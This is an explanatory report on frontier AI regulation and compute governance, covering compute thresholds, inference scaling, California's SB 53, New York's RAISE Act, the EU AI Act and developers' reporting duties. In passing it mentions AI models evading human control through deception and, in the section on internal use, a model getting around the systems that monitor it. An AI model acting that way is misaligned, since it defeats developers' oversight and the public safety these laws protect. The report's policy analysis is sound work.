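# Frontier AI regulation and compute governance: what they cover and why advocates put them first

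## What the two policy areas are and how they fit together

Frontier AI regulation sets binding rules for companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as a duty to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. Compute governance deals with the specialised chips and data centres that AI runs on. A government can count them, pay for them, or decide who gets them. Advocates put these two areas ahead of other AI policy, such as rules on discrimination or deepfakes.

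### Models, training and compute

The AI models at issue are neural networks, which are very large sets of adjustable numbers (called parameters, or weights) that together turn an input into an output. Engineers feed the network data and let a training procedure adjust the numbers until the outputs improve, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. A narrow model learns one job this way, such as recommending videos. A general-purpose model, or foundation model, learns from a broad mass of text, code and often images, and people can then adapt it to a wide range of tasks. Its training usually starts with predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Models that get good at this can also translate, summarise, answer questions and write software.

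Training is the stage in which the parameters change. Inference is running the finished model afterwards to get an answer or have it carry out an action. One training run takes far more computation than one answer, but a popular service produces answers for millions of people every day. Sastry, Heim and colleagues judged in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that inference already used most AI computing power.

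In this field, "compute" means that computing power and, by extension, the chips and data centres that supply it. It is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. FLOP/s is the number of these operations performed per second. Suppose one AI chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second. A cluster of ten thousand such chips running at full speed for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) performs about 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Real clusters perform fewer because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Still, anyone who knows the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran can make a fair estimate of the size of a training run.

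Developers have kept buying more compute because it has kept improving their models. In many areas of AI, researchers have found scaling laws, meaning that a model gets predictably better at the task it is trained on as training compute increases. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, reports that by early 2024 the compute used to train notable models had grown by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years, doubling about every six months. This growth came from better chips and much larger budgets.

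Scaling laws forecast how well a model will predict the next word, which is different from forecasting whether it will be able to find holes in a bank's software, and the difference matters for policy. Sastry and colleagues therefore call training compute only a high-level proxy for capability. Data and algorithms also matter, and a better algorithm can reach the same performance with less compute. Governments are interested in compute because chips are physical objects that somebody has to make and ship, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy.

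### Rules for frontier developers

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) provides the working definition of a frontier model, which is a highly capable foundation model that "could possess dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". Its examples are models that let a non-expert design and make a biological or chemical weapon, mount cyberattacks of unprecedented power, produce persuasive disinformation tailored to each reader, or evade human control through deception.

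The word "could" matters because many of the practices in the paper, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities, apply before anyone knows whether the model has them. A regulator therefore has to select models by some sign other than proven danger. Anderljung and colleagues suggest starting with models trained using a very large amount of compute, but they concede that their definition is too imprecise to go into a law as it stands.

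The definition leaves out narrow models, even dangerous ones. The paper cites an experiment in which researchers had a drug-discovery system search for the most toxic molecules it could find, and it identified over 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. The paper argues that more targeted laws suit such tools better, because whoever builds one intends the harm or can at least foresee it. Where those laws have gaps, it says legislators should fill them. The developer of a general-purpose model, however, may not know what it can do. A foundation model still counts as frontier AI if someone could adapt it to pose a severe risk in one narrow field.

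Anderljung and colleagues point out that dangerous abilities can arise unexpectedly and go undetected, and that safeguards on a widely used model are hard to make reliable. These are reasons to regulate the developer, and not just the businesses and people who use the model. Another reason is that models can spread. In February 2023 Meta announced a language model called LLaMA and let researchers apply for access to its parameters. Within a week, users had posted them on several websites, in breach of the terms. If a rule applies only once somebody misuses a model, there may already be copies that nobody can recall.

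The paper's proposed regime has three building blocks. One is a process for writing safety standards, involving developers, academics, safety and ethics experts, and consumer representatives. The paper proposes an initial set of standards under which developers would assess a model's risks before deployment, have outside experts examine the model, use the results to decide whether and how to release it, and repeat the assessment when new information emerges.

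Another building block is visibility for regulators, who otherwise know far less about a model than the company that built it. Governments can ask or require companies to disclose information, audit them directly or through third parties, and protect employees who report dangers. The remaining block is compliance. The options range from voluntary certification, which the authors think will probably not suffice, to a supervisory authority that can impose penalties, to a licence that a developer must hold before deploying a frontier model or perhaps before training one. The authors would keep licences for the highest-risk activities.

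Anderljung and colleagues present these proposals as one part of a broader policy portfolio. For example, they also want companies that synthesise DNA to screen orders for dangerous sequences, regardless of what is done about AI models. The group includes employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, companies that frontier AI rules would bind, though they note that their involvement does not mean their employers endorse the paper.

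### Policy through chips and data centres

Compute governance means using control over compute, or information about it, to pursue AI policy goals of any kind. Heim and colleagues mention limiting misuse, supporting domestic industry and competing with other countries. The term therefore covers both a government that subsidises chip factories to help its economy and one that wants to stop a dangerous training run.

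Sastry and colleagues divide the field by what compute lets a government do. It can gain visibility into who is building and running large models. Cloud companies could report their customers' largest training runs, or countries could keep an international register of AI chips. The Chip Security Act, a current American proposal, goes further. It would have the Commerce Department require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for exported advanced chips, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

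A government can also change the allocation of compute. The United States and Britain have set up national research resources to give academics computing power they could not otherwise afford, and the United States and the European Union have each committed about $50 billion in subsidies to chip manufacturing. Finally, regulators can use compute to enforce rules. They might cut off a violator's access to compute, or require chips that can link up only in small groups and so cannot train a large model. One speculative design would require several parties, each holding part of a digital key, to approve a training run. Export controls, which deny chips to particular countries or buyers, fall partly under allocation and partly under enforcement.

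Governments already subsidise chips and restrict their export, but some of the enforcement schemes depend on hardware that did not exist when the report came out. The report's authors disagreed about which mechanisms would be desirable, and they warn of threats to privacy and of concentrated power. Six of them had also co-written the 2023 paper on frontier regulation, so agreement between the two literatures is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected authors would be.

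### Where the areas overlap

A rule counts as frontier AI regulation because of whom it binds and as compute governance because of the policy tool it uses, so the same rule can be both.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Mapping AI Policy*. The duty to publish is frontier AI regulation but not compute governance, because a developer meets it by publishing a document, and nobody has to inspect, count or withhold chips. This is true even when a law uses a compute figure to decide which developers it covers.

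A chip export licence is a form of compute governance but not of frontier AI regulation. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, needs a licence from the US Commerce Department to sell its H200 chip to a Chinese company, and the department decides case by case, as Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* explains. The licence covers the hardware and its buyer, so the department can approve or refuse a sale regardless of how carefully the buyer tests its models.

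A reporting duty that depends on training compute belongs to both areas. The best-known example is in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023. Companies had to notify the government when they were training, or planning to train, a foundation model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model. The amount of compute determined which companies had to report, and the reports covered the model's safety. Before the order, Sastry and colleagues note, the US government typically heard of a new advanced model only after its developer had announced it publicly. The order also required owners of very large clusters to report their location and total computing power. That requirement belongs only to compute governance, since it could apply to a company that wasn't training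 a model. The Trump administration has since rescinded the order.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the House of Representatives, is harder to classify. It deals with risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reports, which are standard frontier regulation. But it covers only developers who train models above the same 10²⁶ figure, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Whether using compute only as a measure makes the whole bill compute governance is partly a matter of taste, but the bill does depend on compute remaining a decent guide to which models are dangerous.

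### The border with other AI policy

Most AI legislation falls into neither area. American state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to the Institute for Law & AI, and the press tends to call all of them "AI legislation". The institute's primer sorts measures by why they intervene, how they intervene, and where they apply along the path from chip to harm. The first question concerns the type of harm, which may be disinformation, biased automated decisions, loss of privacy, economic damage from automation, a security threat or psychological injury. The second concerns whether the measure prevents harm or responds to it, whether it concentrates power, whether anyone can enforce it, and whether regulation is the right tool at all. The third concerns the target, which may be chip makers, cloud providers, data suppliers, model developers, the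 companies that deploy applications, the platforms that carry the results, or end users.

Here is how five actual measures come out.

| Measure | Harm addressed | Design | Actor targeted | Policy area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado AI Act, as enacted in 2024 | Discrimination by automated systems | Prevention: reasonable care, risk management, impact assessments | Developers of high-risk systems | Other AI policy |
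| TAKE IT DOWN Act (federal) | Intimate deepfakes without consent | Response: removal after notification | Online platforms, and people who share the images | Other AI policy |
| Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act | Loss of privacy | Prevention: opt-in consent before collection | Those who collect biometric data | Other AI policy |
| California SB 53 | Catastrophic security threats | Mostly prevention: published safety frameworks, with incident reports and civil penalties | Large frontier developers | Frontier AI regulation |
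| US chip export controls | Security threats from foreign rivals | Prevention: denial of hardware without a licence | Chip designers and manufacturers | Compute governance |

Frontier AI regulation roughly covers measures that bind model developers and address severe threats to public safety. Compute governance covers measures that apply to chips and cloud computing, whatever harm they are meant to prevent. Neither the actor a measure binds nor the harm it addresses is enough on its own to classify it. Colorado and California both bind developers, but the Colorado Act is about discrimination, so a company could comply with it fully and still release a model that helps with a biological weapon. California's SB 53 and the chip controls both address security but have almost nothing else in common.

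The sorting is imperfect. Anderljung and colleagues list mass-produced personal disinformation among their dangerous capabilities, but it would belong with deepfakes under the institute's scheme. Jobs and copyright are easier to place outside. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which extends an artist's publicity rights to AI-generated voices, addresses an economic harm in the entertainment business. The institute's list of harms omits copyright in training material because it covers damage from using AI, not from making it, though licensing schemes for such material appear among the measures for data suppliers.

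### Timeline, October 2022 to December 2026

The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law at the start of December 2026, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). US action on AI therefore consists of chip rules, executive orders, state laws and pending bills. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), gives the fullest account of the past year's chip decisions.

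| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| October 7, 2022 | The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. | Sastry and colleagues |
| October 2023 | Washington tightens the rules to catch chips designed to fall just below the limits. | Reuters |
| October 30, 2023 | President Biden issues Executive Order 14110, with reporting duties that depend on training compute. | Sastry and colleagues |
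| January 2025 | The Biden administration extends the chip licence requirement worldwide. | Reuters |
| May 2025 | The Trump administration announces that it will not enforce the worldwide rule. | Reuters |
| July 1, 2025 | The Senate votes 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. | Broadband Breakfast |
| September 2025 | California's SB 53 becomes law. | Institute for Law & AI |
| December 2025 | The Trump administration agrees to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. | Lau and colleagues |
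| December 11, 2025 | Executive Order 14365 directs a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. | Broadband Breakfast |
| December 2025 | New York's RAISE Act, a law largely similar to SB 53, receives the governor's signature. | Institute for Law & AI |
| March 20, 2026 | The White House publishes a legislative framework for a single national AI standard. | Broadband Breakfast |
| July 23, 2026 | Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduce the FRONTIER Act. | Broadband Breakfast |
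| November 16, 2026 | The Commerce Department issues an interim rule on Chinese developers' rental of restricted chips in overseas data centres. | Lau and colleagues |
| November 19, 2026 | Trahan releases an outline of a rewritten FRONTIER Act that would let stricter state laws stand. | Broadband Breakfast |
| December 3, 2026 | Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott clears three chip bills for the annual defence bill, which still awaits passage. | Eastland |

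## How a rule decides which models and companies it covers

A rule can use any of three triggers to decide what it covers: the amount of compute used to train a model, test results showing that the model can do something dangerous, or the size of the company behind it. California's SB 53 combines compute with size. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the department must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, how complex it is to determine whether the law applies, and whether anyone other than the developer can verify the answer. These criteria are useful for judging any trigger, and none of the three triggers does well on all of them.

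### Training compute

A compute trigger depends on the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. Developers can estimate it from two numbers they have to choose anyway, the size of the model and the amount of training data:

C = 6ND

C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. The network uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition to predict a token, and working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more operations.

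Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes an estimated 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵. A model with 1 trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens comes to 1.2 × 10²⁶, just over the 10²⁶ threshold in the American state laws. For models that use only part of their network for each token, the estimate uses only the active parameters, so it can be much lower than the model's total size suggests.

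Suppose a company has 100,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and it uses 40% of that capacity. The chips perform 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, so they pass the European threshold in under three days and reach 10²⁶ operations in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. A company that plans a run of this size will know well in advance that it is going to cross the threshold. The definition of "frontier developer" in SB 53 relies on this. It includes anyone who has started training a model and intends to use enough compute, so the law can apply to a company months before it has anything to release.

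SB 53 counts more compute than the 6ND formula does. It adds the compute for the original training run to the compute for any later fine-tuning (further training on narrower data), reinforcement learning (training in which the model attempts tasks and a score for each attempt guides the adjustments) and other material modifications. Reinforcement learning can take a lot of compute because the model has to generate all the attempts. A developer close to the threshold therefore can't rely on 6ND alone.

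Verification is the weak point of compute thresholds. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the European, American and British approaches and found that all relied on compute figures that developers reported themselves. None had an independent technical way to check that the figures were accurate or that developers had disclosed every relevant run. Outsiders can estimate training compute as 6ND only if they know the model's parameter count (N) and the number of training tokens (D).

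### The thresholds in law

The legal test in the EU AI Act is whether a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have them. The developer can try to rebut this presumption by showing that its model lacks those capabilities despite the compute. Under the American laws, the developer has no such option, because a foundation model above the compute threshold is a frontier model by definition.

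Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a compute threshold for clusters as well as the threshold of 10²⁶ operations for models. It covered clusters with a capacity above 10²⁰ operations per second and network connections above 100 gigabits per second, which are fast enough for the chips to work on one task. The 100,000 chips in the example above have a theoretical capacity of exactly 10²⁰ operations per second, so a cluster at the threshold could train a reportable model in about a month.

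| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Training compute | Other lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | None in the presumption itself, which the developer can rebut |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Revoked | More than 10²⁶ operations | Clusters above 10²⁰ operations per second with fast networking |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue |
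| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect January 1, 2027, with some duties from 2028 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue |

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls the three state definitions "materially identical". A developer doesn't have to be based in one of these states to be covered. New York's law applies to developers who make their models available there, and Illinois's applies to those who develop, deploy or operate a frontier model at least partly in the state.

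According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a business that only uses, hosts or builds applications on another company's model is not a frontier developer under the New York law. Fine-tuning is a harder case, because the compute counted for a fine-tuned model includes the original training run. But the definition of a frontier developer depends on how much compute "the person has used, or intends to use", so a small firm that lightly modifies another company's very large model probably doesn't become a frontier developer.

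The version of the RAISE Act that the New York State Senate first passed had a more elaborate test, under which a model qualified only if its training compute also cost more than $100 million. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, the 29-day run above would cost about $140 million and pass both tests. But as computing gets cheaper, a run of 10²⁶ operations will eventually cost less than $100 million, and the law would then have stopped covering models of that size without being amended. The original version also set a separate $5 million threshold for models made by distillation, in which a developer trains one model to reproduce what a more capable one does. A distilled model can acquire some of the more capable model's abilities with a fraction of the compute.

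The amended definition in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) has neither provision and uses almost the same words as California's. This uniformity makes compliance easier for developers covered in several states, but it leaves New York with a fixed number that does not adjust automatically and no special treatment of distilled models. New York's supervisory office can recommend updates in its annual reports, but those begin only in 2028.

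### Demonstrated capability

The most direct way to decide whether a rule should cover a model that might help someone break into a power grid is to test whether it can. The US government now uses this kind of trigger, but only in a voluntary scheme. An executive order of June 2026 gave federal agencies until August 1 to develop a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. The order contains no compute figure, and the director of the National Security Agency determines which models are covered.

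A trigger based on capability tests can cover a cheap model that turns out to be dangerous and exempt an expensive, harmless one. But a test of hacking ability will miss a model that is mediocre at hacking and good at designing pathogens. It will also cover a model built to find software flaws so that defenders can fix them, since attackers use the same ability. And a test result is only a lower limit on what a model can do, because someone with more time or better tools may get more out of it than the testers did.

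The bigger difficulty, as Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, is that we often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained or even deployed it. By then somebody may have stolen it. A duty to secure a model during training can't depend on a test that nobody can run until the model exists. In the American scheme, classification adds to the problem because developers can't work out in advance where the line falls, and the public can't check afterwards whether the agency applied it fairly.

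The state laws first select developers by compute, then require large frontier developers to test their models for dangerous capabilities. These companies set the thresholds for their own tests, so they decide what level of capability counts as dangerous.

### Company size

The state laws measure size by revenue. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. This includes all revenue, not only revenue from AI. The figure comes from the company's accounts, so it is simple to establish and, at least when those accounts are published, easy for others to check.

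These laws use revenue only to sort companies that have already crossed the compute threshold, so a bank with $50 billion in revenue has no duties under them if it only runs a customer-service chatbot. A small laboratory that belongs to a large group, however, counts as a large company if it trains a frontier model.

Revenue shows whether a company can afford to comply, which has little to do with how dangerous its models are. A start-up with billions from investors and nothing yet to sell could train one of the most capable models in the world and owe only the lighter duties, such as a short transparency report and incident reports. Revenue thresholds also take effect late, since a company whose sales take off in February still counts as "small" until the following January, a long time in this industry.

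Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that New York at first defined large developers by compute, then switched to California's revenue test when it amended the act. Spending on research and development would be a better indicator than revenue in one respect, because a company spends that money before it has a product. It would be harder to check, since companies have some freedom in what they book as research. A rule could also count users, which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) mentions as a measure of a model's impact, but that count comes too late for any duty that should apply before release.

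### How many models and companies the lines catch

Only "a handful" of models exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). The firm cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, but names neither the analysts nor their method, so these are rough figures at best. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* says that no current model meets the threshold and that the threshold is several factors of ten above current models. This is hard to believe, because Belfield gives 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, OpenAI's model from 2023, which is only a factor of five below the threshold. That two reputable institutions disagree about whether a law covers anyone strongly suggests that the compute figures are not both public and checked.

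The EU's threshold is ten times lower than the American one, so it must cover more models. GPT-4 is already above it. Sastry and colleagues reported that training compute was doubling about every six months. At that pace, it grows tenfold in about 20 months, so the two thresholds are closer than they look, and each will cover many more models if nobody raises it. The EU AI Act allows updates to its threshold but provides no formula for them. Ansari's hardware paper cites a proposal by Erben and colleagues to raise the European threshold to 10²⁶ and review it periodically.

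Belfield estimated in 2024 that international governance of frontier AI could focus on the five to ten largest companies. That fits a regime that covers a handful of models. If 200 models exceeded the compute threshold, which companies are covered would depend much less on that threshold and, under the state laws, more on the revenue threshold.

### What inference does to a training threshold

A compute threshold works only if training compute helps predict what a model can do. Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, challenged this assumption in 2024, when the first thresholds were new. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) summarises her argument that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, that more compute does not always mean more risk, and that thresholds ignore what people can get out of a model after training. OpenAI's o1, announced the same year as Hooker's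 critique, supports the last point because it gives better answers to hard problems when it spends more computation on each of them.

Developers have since relied heavily on this technique, known as inference scaling. A model can write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or make many attempts and pick the best one. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, works out the consequences for thresholds. Earlier research suggests that ten times more inference compute often improves performance as much as three to ten times more pre-training, the initial stage of learning from a mass of text. From this he takes a rule of thumb:

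effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

If a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the European threshold, uses 10,000 (10⁴) times the usual inference compute, the formula gives 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8. The model would perform like one trained with about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which Ord rounds to 10²⁷. Even with the most cautious exchange rate in the research he cites, 0.5 instead of 0.7, the result is 10²⁶. A model well below every threshold in the table could therefore match models at or above the American threshold.

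The gains from using more computation per answer are largest where a solution is easy to check, as in mathematics and programming, or where a task takes many steps. Many techniques also reach a plateau beyond which further computation doesn't help. Ord doubts that a model of GPT-4's level could make good use of 100,000 times the compute, although he notes that OpenAI's later o3 model used 10,000 times as much as the company's smallest reasoning model. Cost also limits the use of extra computation. If an answer normally costs one cent, 10,000 times the computation costs $100. Few people would pay that for a recipe, but it's cheap for a problem whose solution is worth far more to someone. So the threshold is least reliable for a few difficult, valuable tasks, which may well include the cyber tasks that worry governments.

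Some of Ord's premises look weaker now. When he wrote, it was unclear whether pre-training had stalled at about GPT-4's scale, with further progress coming from inference. If several models have since passed 10²⁶ FLOP, developers have kept increasing total training compute, and the largest training runs are still a reasonable place to look for the most capable models. But a training-compute threshold still misses models below it that gain a lot from inference.

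Ord also distinguishes inference spent on users' tasks from inference spent during training. In training, a laboratory can let a model reason at length, keep the best results, and train a new model to produce them directly. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way. It searched through thousands of possible continuations to improve on its network's first guess, and the network then learned to predict the improved choice. The American state laws would count at least some of this computation because they include reinforcement learning, but they don't expressly mention computation that one model uses to write training data for another. This omission could become substantial if such data makes up a large part of future models' training data.

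Ord thinks it would be difficult for legislators to count inference towards the threshold as well. The current approach regulates dangerous objects, whereas the inference total depends on how people use the object, so the same model could cross the threshold as people used it more. He tentatively suggests covering all models above 10²⁶, plus those above a lower figure such as 10²⁴ whose developers have trained them to benefit from heavy inference. He concedes that this is more complicated and loses some of the clarity that made thresholds attractive.

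*Beyond Training* compares the EU AI Act, the revoked US executive order and Britain's non-statutory code of practice, and finds that all three base their obligations on training compute and none attaches an obligation to inference. The comparison leaves out the American state laws. Inference doesn't determine which models they cover either, but some of their duties apply to it. SB 53, for example, requires large frontier developers to assess catastrophic risks from using their frontier models inside the company, and that use is inference. Ansari concludes that training thresholds are worth keeping as an early screen but need other rules alongside them.

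### Was compute chosen because it is easy to count?

Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue in *The LLM Mirage* that American policy adopted compute as a convenient measure without defining the harm it wanted to prevent, and that the measure gradually became the goal. In their account, officials feared biological weapons and cyberattacks, but intent and the circumstances of use are hard to measure. Compute is measurable, and it fits the licences and thresholds that export officials already know how to administer. One of their examples is Executive Order 14110, which justified its rules by the danger of weapons but applied them according to the size of the training run.

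They point to dangerous systems that no frontier threshold would cover. Ukraine's military uses models with only millions of parameters, about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, on hardware roughly 14 times less powerful than an Nvidia H200. Researchers have also published a dataset for training a model to recognise radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. Compute thresholds are the wrong tool for controlling military AI in general.

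SB 53 and its counterparts, however, deal with general-purpose models that might help cause mass casualties or escape their developers' control, and they leave targeting software to other laws. The drone example is therefore much stronger evidence against the claim that chip controls prevent the military use of AI than against a threshold for safety reports. Gupta and Reddie's point about convenience does apply to the state laws. Legislators who have not said exactly which capability they fear cannot tell whether 10²⁶ is too high or too low.

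One paper favors defining AI weapons by intent and demonstrated capability, with continually updated tests to keep the thresholds accurate. Its definition includes systems that can cause "physical, digital, or psychological harm" or create an asymmetric advantage in conflict. This definition would need to be much narrower before a developer could tell whether it applied, and any test-based version would also face Belfield's timing problem.

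### Compute as a filter, and the case for regulating companies

Defenders of compute thresholds can accept most of this criticism, because they claim less for compute than their critics suppose. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that training compute should serve as a first filter, used to identify models that deserve a closer look but not to decide what precautions they need. Belfield takes a similar view and adds that the burden is small, because only a few companies can afford a frontier training run, they do one only once or twice a year, and compliance costs little compared with the run itself. Everyone else has no paperwork to file. If a harmless model exceeds the threshold, its developer has to do only some testing and reporting.

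Missing a model that should be covered is a more serious error than covering one unnecessarily, and a filter can't correct it because models below the threshold never get a closer look. Belfield expects compute to keep driving progress at the frontier, and says his proposals would be much less compelling if scaling laws began to fail or algorithms improved significantly. Falling compute requirements would make the threshold less reliable even without inference scaling. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools", and recommend that policymakers be able to replace the metric as well as the number.

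In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed placing duties on the company as a whole rather than on individual models, using a trigger such as its spending on AI research and development. A good practical argument for this is that much of what can go wrong at a frontier developer depends on how the organisation works, including how it protects its models from theft, who can overrule the safety team, and what it lets its own systems do internally. These practices don't change when one model falls slightly below a compute threshold.

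Existing state laws require a company to have internal governance, but they tie most duties to its "frontier models". Under SB 53, for example, a frontier developer must report critical safety incidents that involve a frontier model, but is only "encouraged" to report those that involve its other foundation models. If a leading company released a smaller model that became dangerous with a lot of inference, the state could not require a report about that model, even though it would already have identified the company and set up a reporting channel. A company-based rule could close this gap without measuring inference.

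A rule that covers only large companies would do nothing about a dangerous model from a smaller one. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may require further legislation. A spending trigger would probably miss the same companies, since falling compute requirements and the reuse of existing models let developers build capable models without spending much. Regulating companies therefore addresses inference scaling at the large laboratories well but does little about the spread of capable models beyond them.

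## What regulated developers must do: plans, disclosure, incident reports and audits

The laws mostly require regulated developers to provide information. A developer has to write a safety plan, report on each new model and tell the authorities when something goes wrong. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called this a "very light-touch approach" when it analysed SB 53 as a bill. Neither SB 53 nor Illinois's SB 315 prohibits a company from releasing a dangerous model, but both penalise a large developer that doesn't follow its own plan.

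Larkfield, an imaginary company, earns $2 billion a year, has offices in California, New York and Illinois, and sells in Europe. In January 2028, when the duties in all three state laws will apply, it starts training a model using more than 10²⁶ operations.

### The safety plan

Larkfield needs a written plan for dealing with catastrophic risk, which the state laws call a frontier AI framework. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model would have to do so in one of three ways:

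- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

Information that people can already get in much the same form elsewhere doesn't count.

The framework must cover ten topics, including the capability levels at which Larkfield would consider a model potentially catastrophic, the precautions it takes at those levels, its use of outside assessors and its protection of unreleased model weights. Larkfield must publish the framework, follow it and review it every year.

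This requirement is weak because Larkfield only has to describe how it "approaches" each topic, and the statute sets no minimum standard for any of them. Larkfield could decide that a model becomes dangerous when it helps a biology student follow a published protocol, or only when it designs a new pathogen unaided, and either choice would satisfy the law. Suppose the model crosses one of Larkfield's thresholds and the framework rules out release. Nothing in the statute stops Larkfield from loosening the framework, releasing the model, and publishing the revised framework with a justification up to 30 days later.

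New York may end up with firmer requirements. Davis Wright Tremaine reports that Governor Kathy Hochul sought changes to the original RAISE Act because it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The amended act follows California's approach but also gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules, which the department could use to specify what a plan must contain.

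Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect both the models and their physical infrastructure against cyberattack. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out detailed steps for meeting these duties. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show the Commission another adequate way of complying. If Larkfield signs, it will write a framework much like its American one and give the Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy.

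### Testing and security before release

By spring Larkfield has a testable version of the model. The EU AI Act directly requires Larkfield to test it, including with red-team tests. California requires testing less directly, by making Larkfield describe in its framework how it assesses dangerous capabilities and then follow that framework.

Even careful testing can miss rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 attempts and Larkfield runs 1,000 trials, the chance of seeing it at least once is

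1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095

or a little under 10%. After release, a million similar attempts by users would produce the behaviour about 100 times. Larkfield could honestly report that it had found nothing.

Larkfield's engineers will probably use the model before any customer does, and a model can cause harm inside the company, for example by getting around the systems that monitor it. SB 53 therefore requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer specifies another "reasonable schedule". They are confidential, and only officials with a specific need to know may read them.

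Larkfield also has to protect the model's weights, since a thief who copied them could run the model without the company's safeguards. The state laws require the framework to cover security against outsiders and employees, but they set no standard of protection. The EU requires an adequate level of protection. That standard is vague, but the regulator can enforce it even if the company's own plan is poor.

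### The report at release

Larkfield must publish a transparency report by the time it releases the model in June. Every frontier developer must include basic facts, such as the model's intended uses, supported languages and any restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Larkfield can put all this in its system card, the technical document that developers commonly publish with a new model. Illinois also calls for the risk summaries to be machine-readable, to make the company's claims easier to check.

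The company writes the summaries and may redact them to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must explain each redaction as far as it safely can and keep the full text for five years. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. But readers who see only a redacted summary will struggle to spot a false statement.

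The original RAISE Act would have let New York's attorney general read the unredacted safety plan, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. In the final version, a new office in the Department of Financial Services oversees the law and receives developers' reports instead. Under the EU code, developers routinely give the regulator full information. Larkfield would send the AI Office a detailed model report and publish a summary only where that helps to assess or reduce the risks. The public therefore gets more documents in the US than in the EU, though the EU regulator probably gets better ones than its American counterparts.

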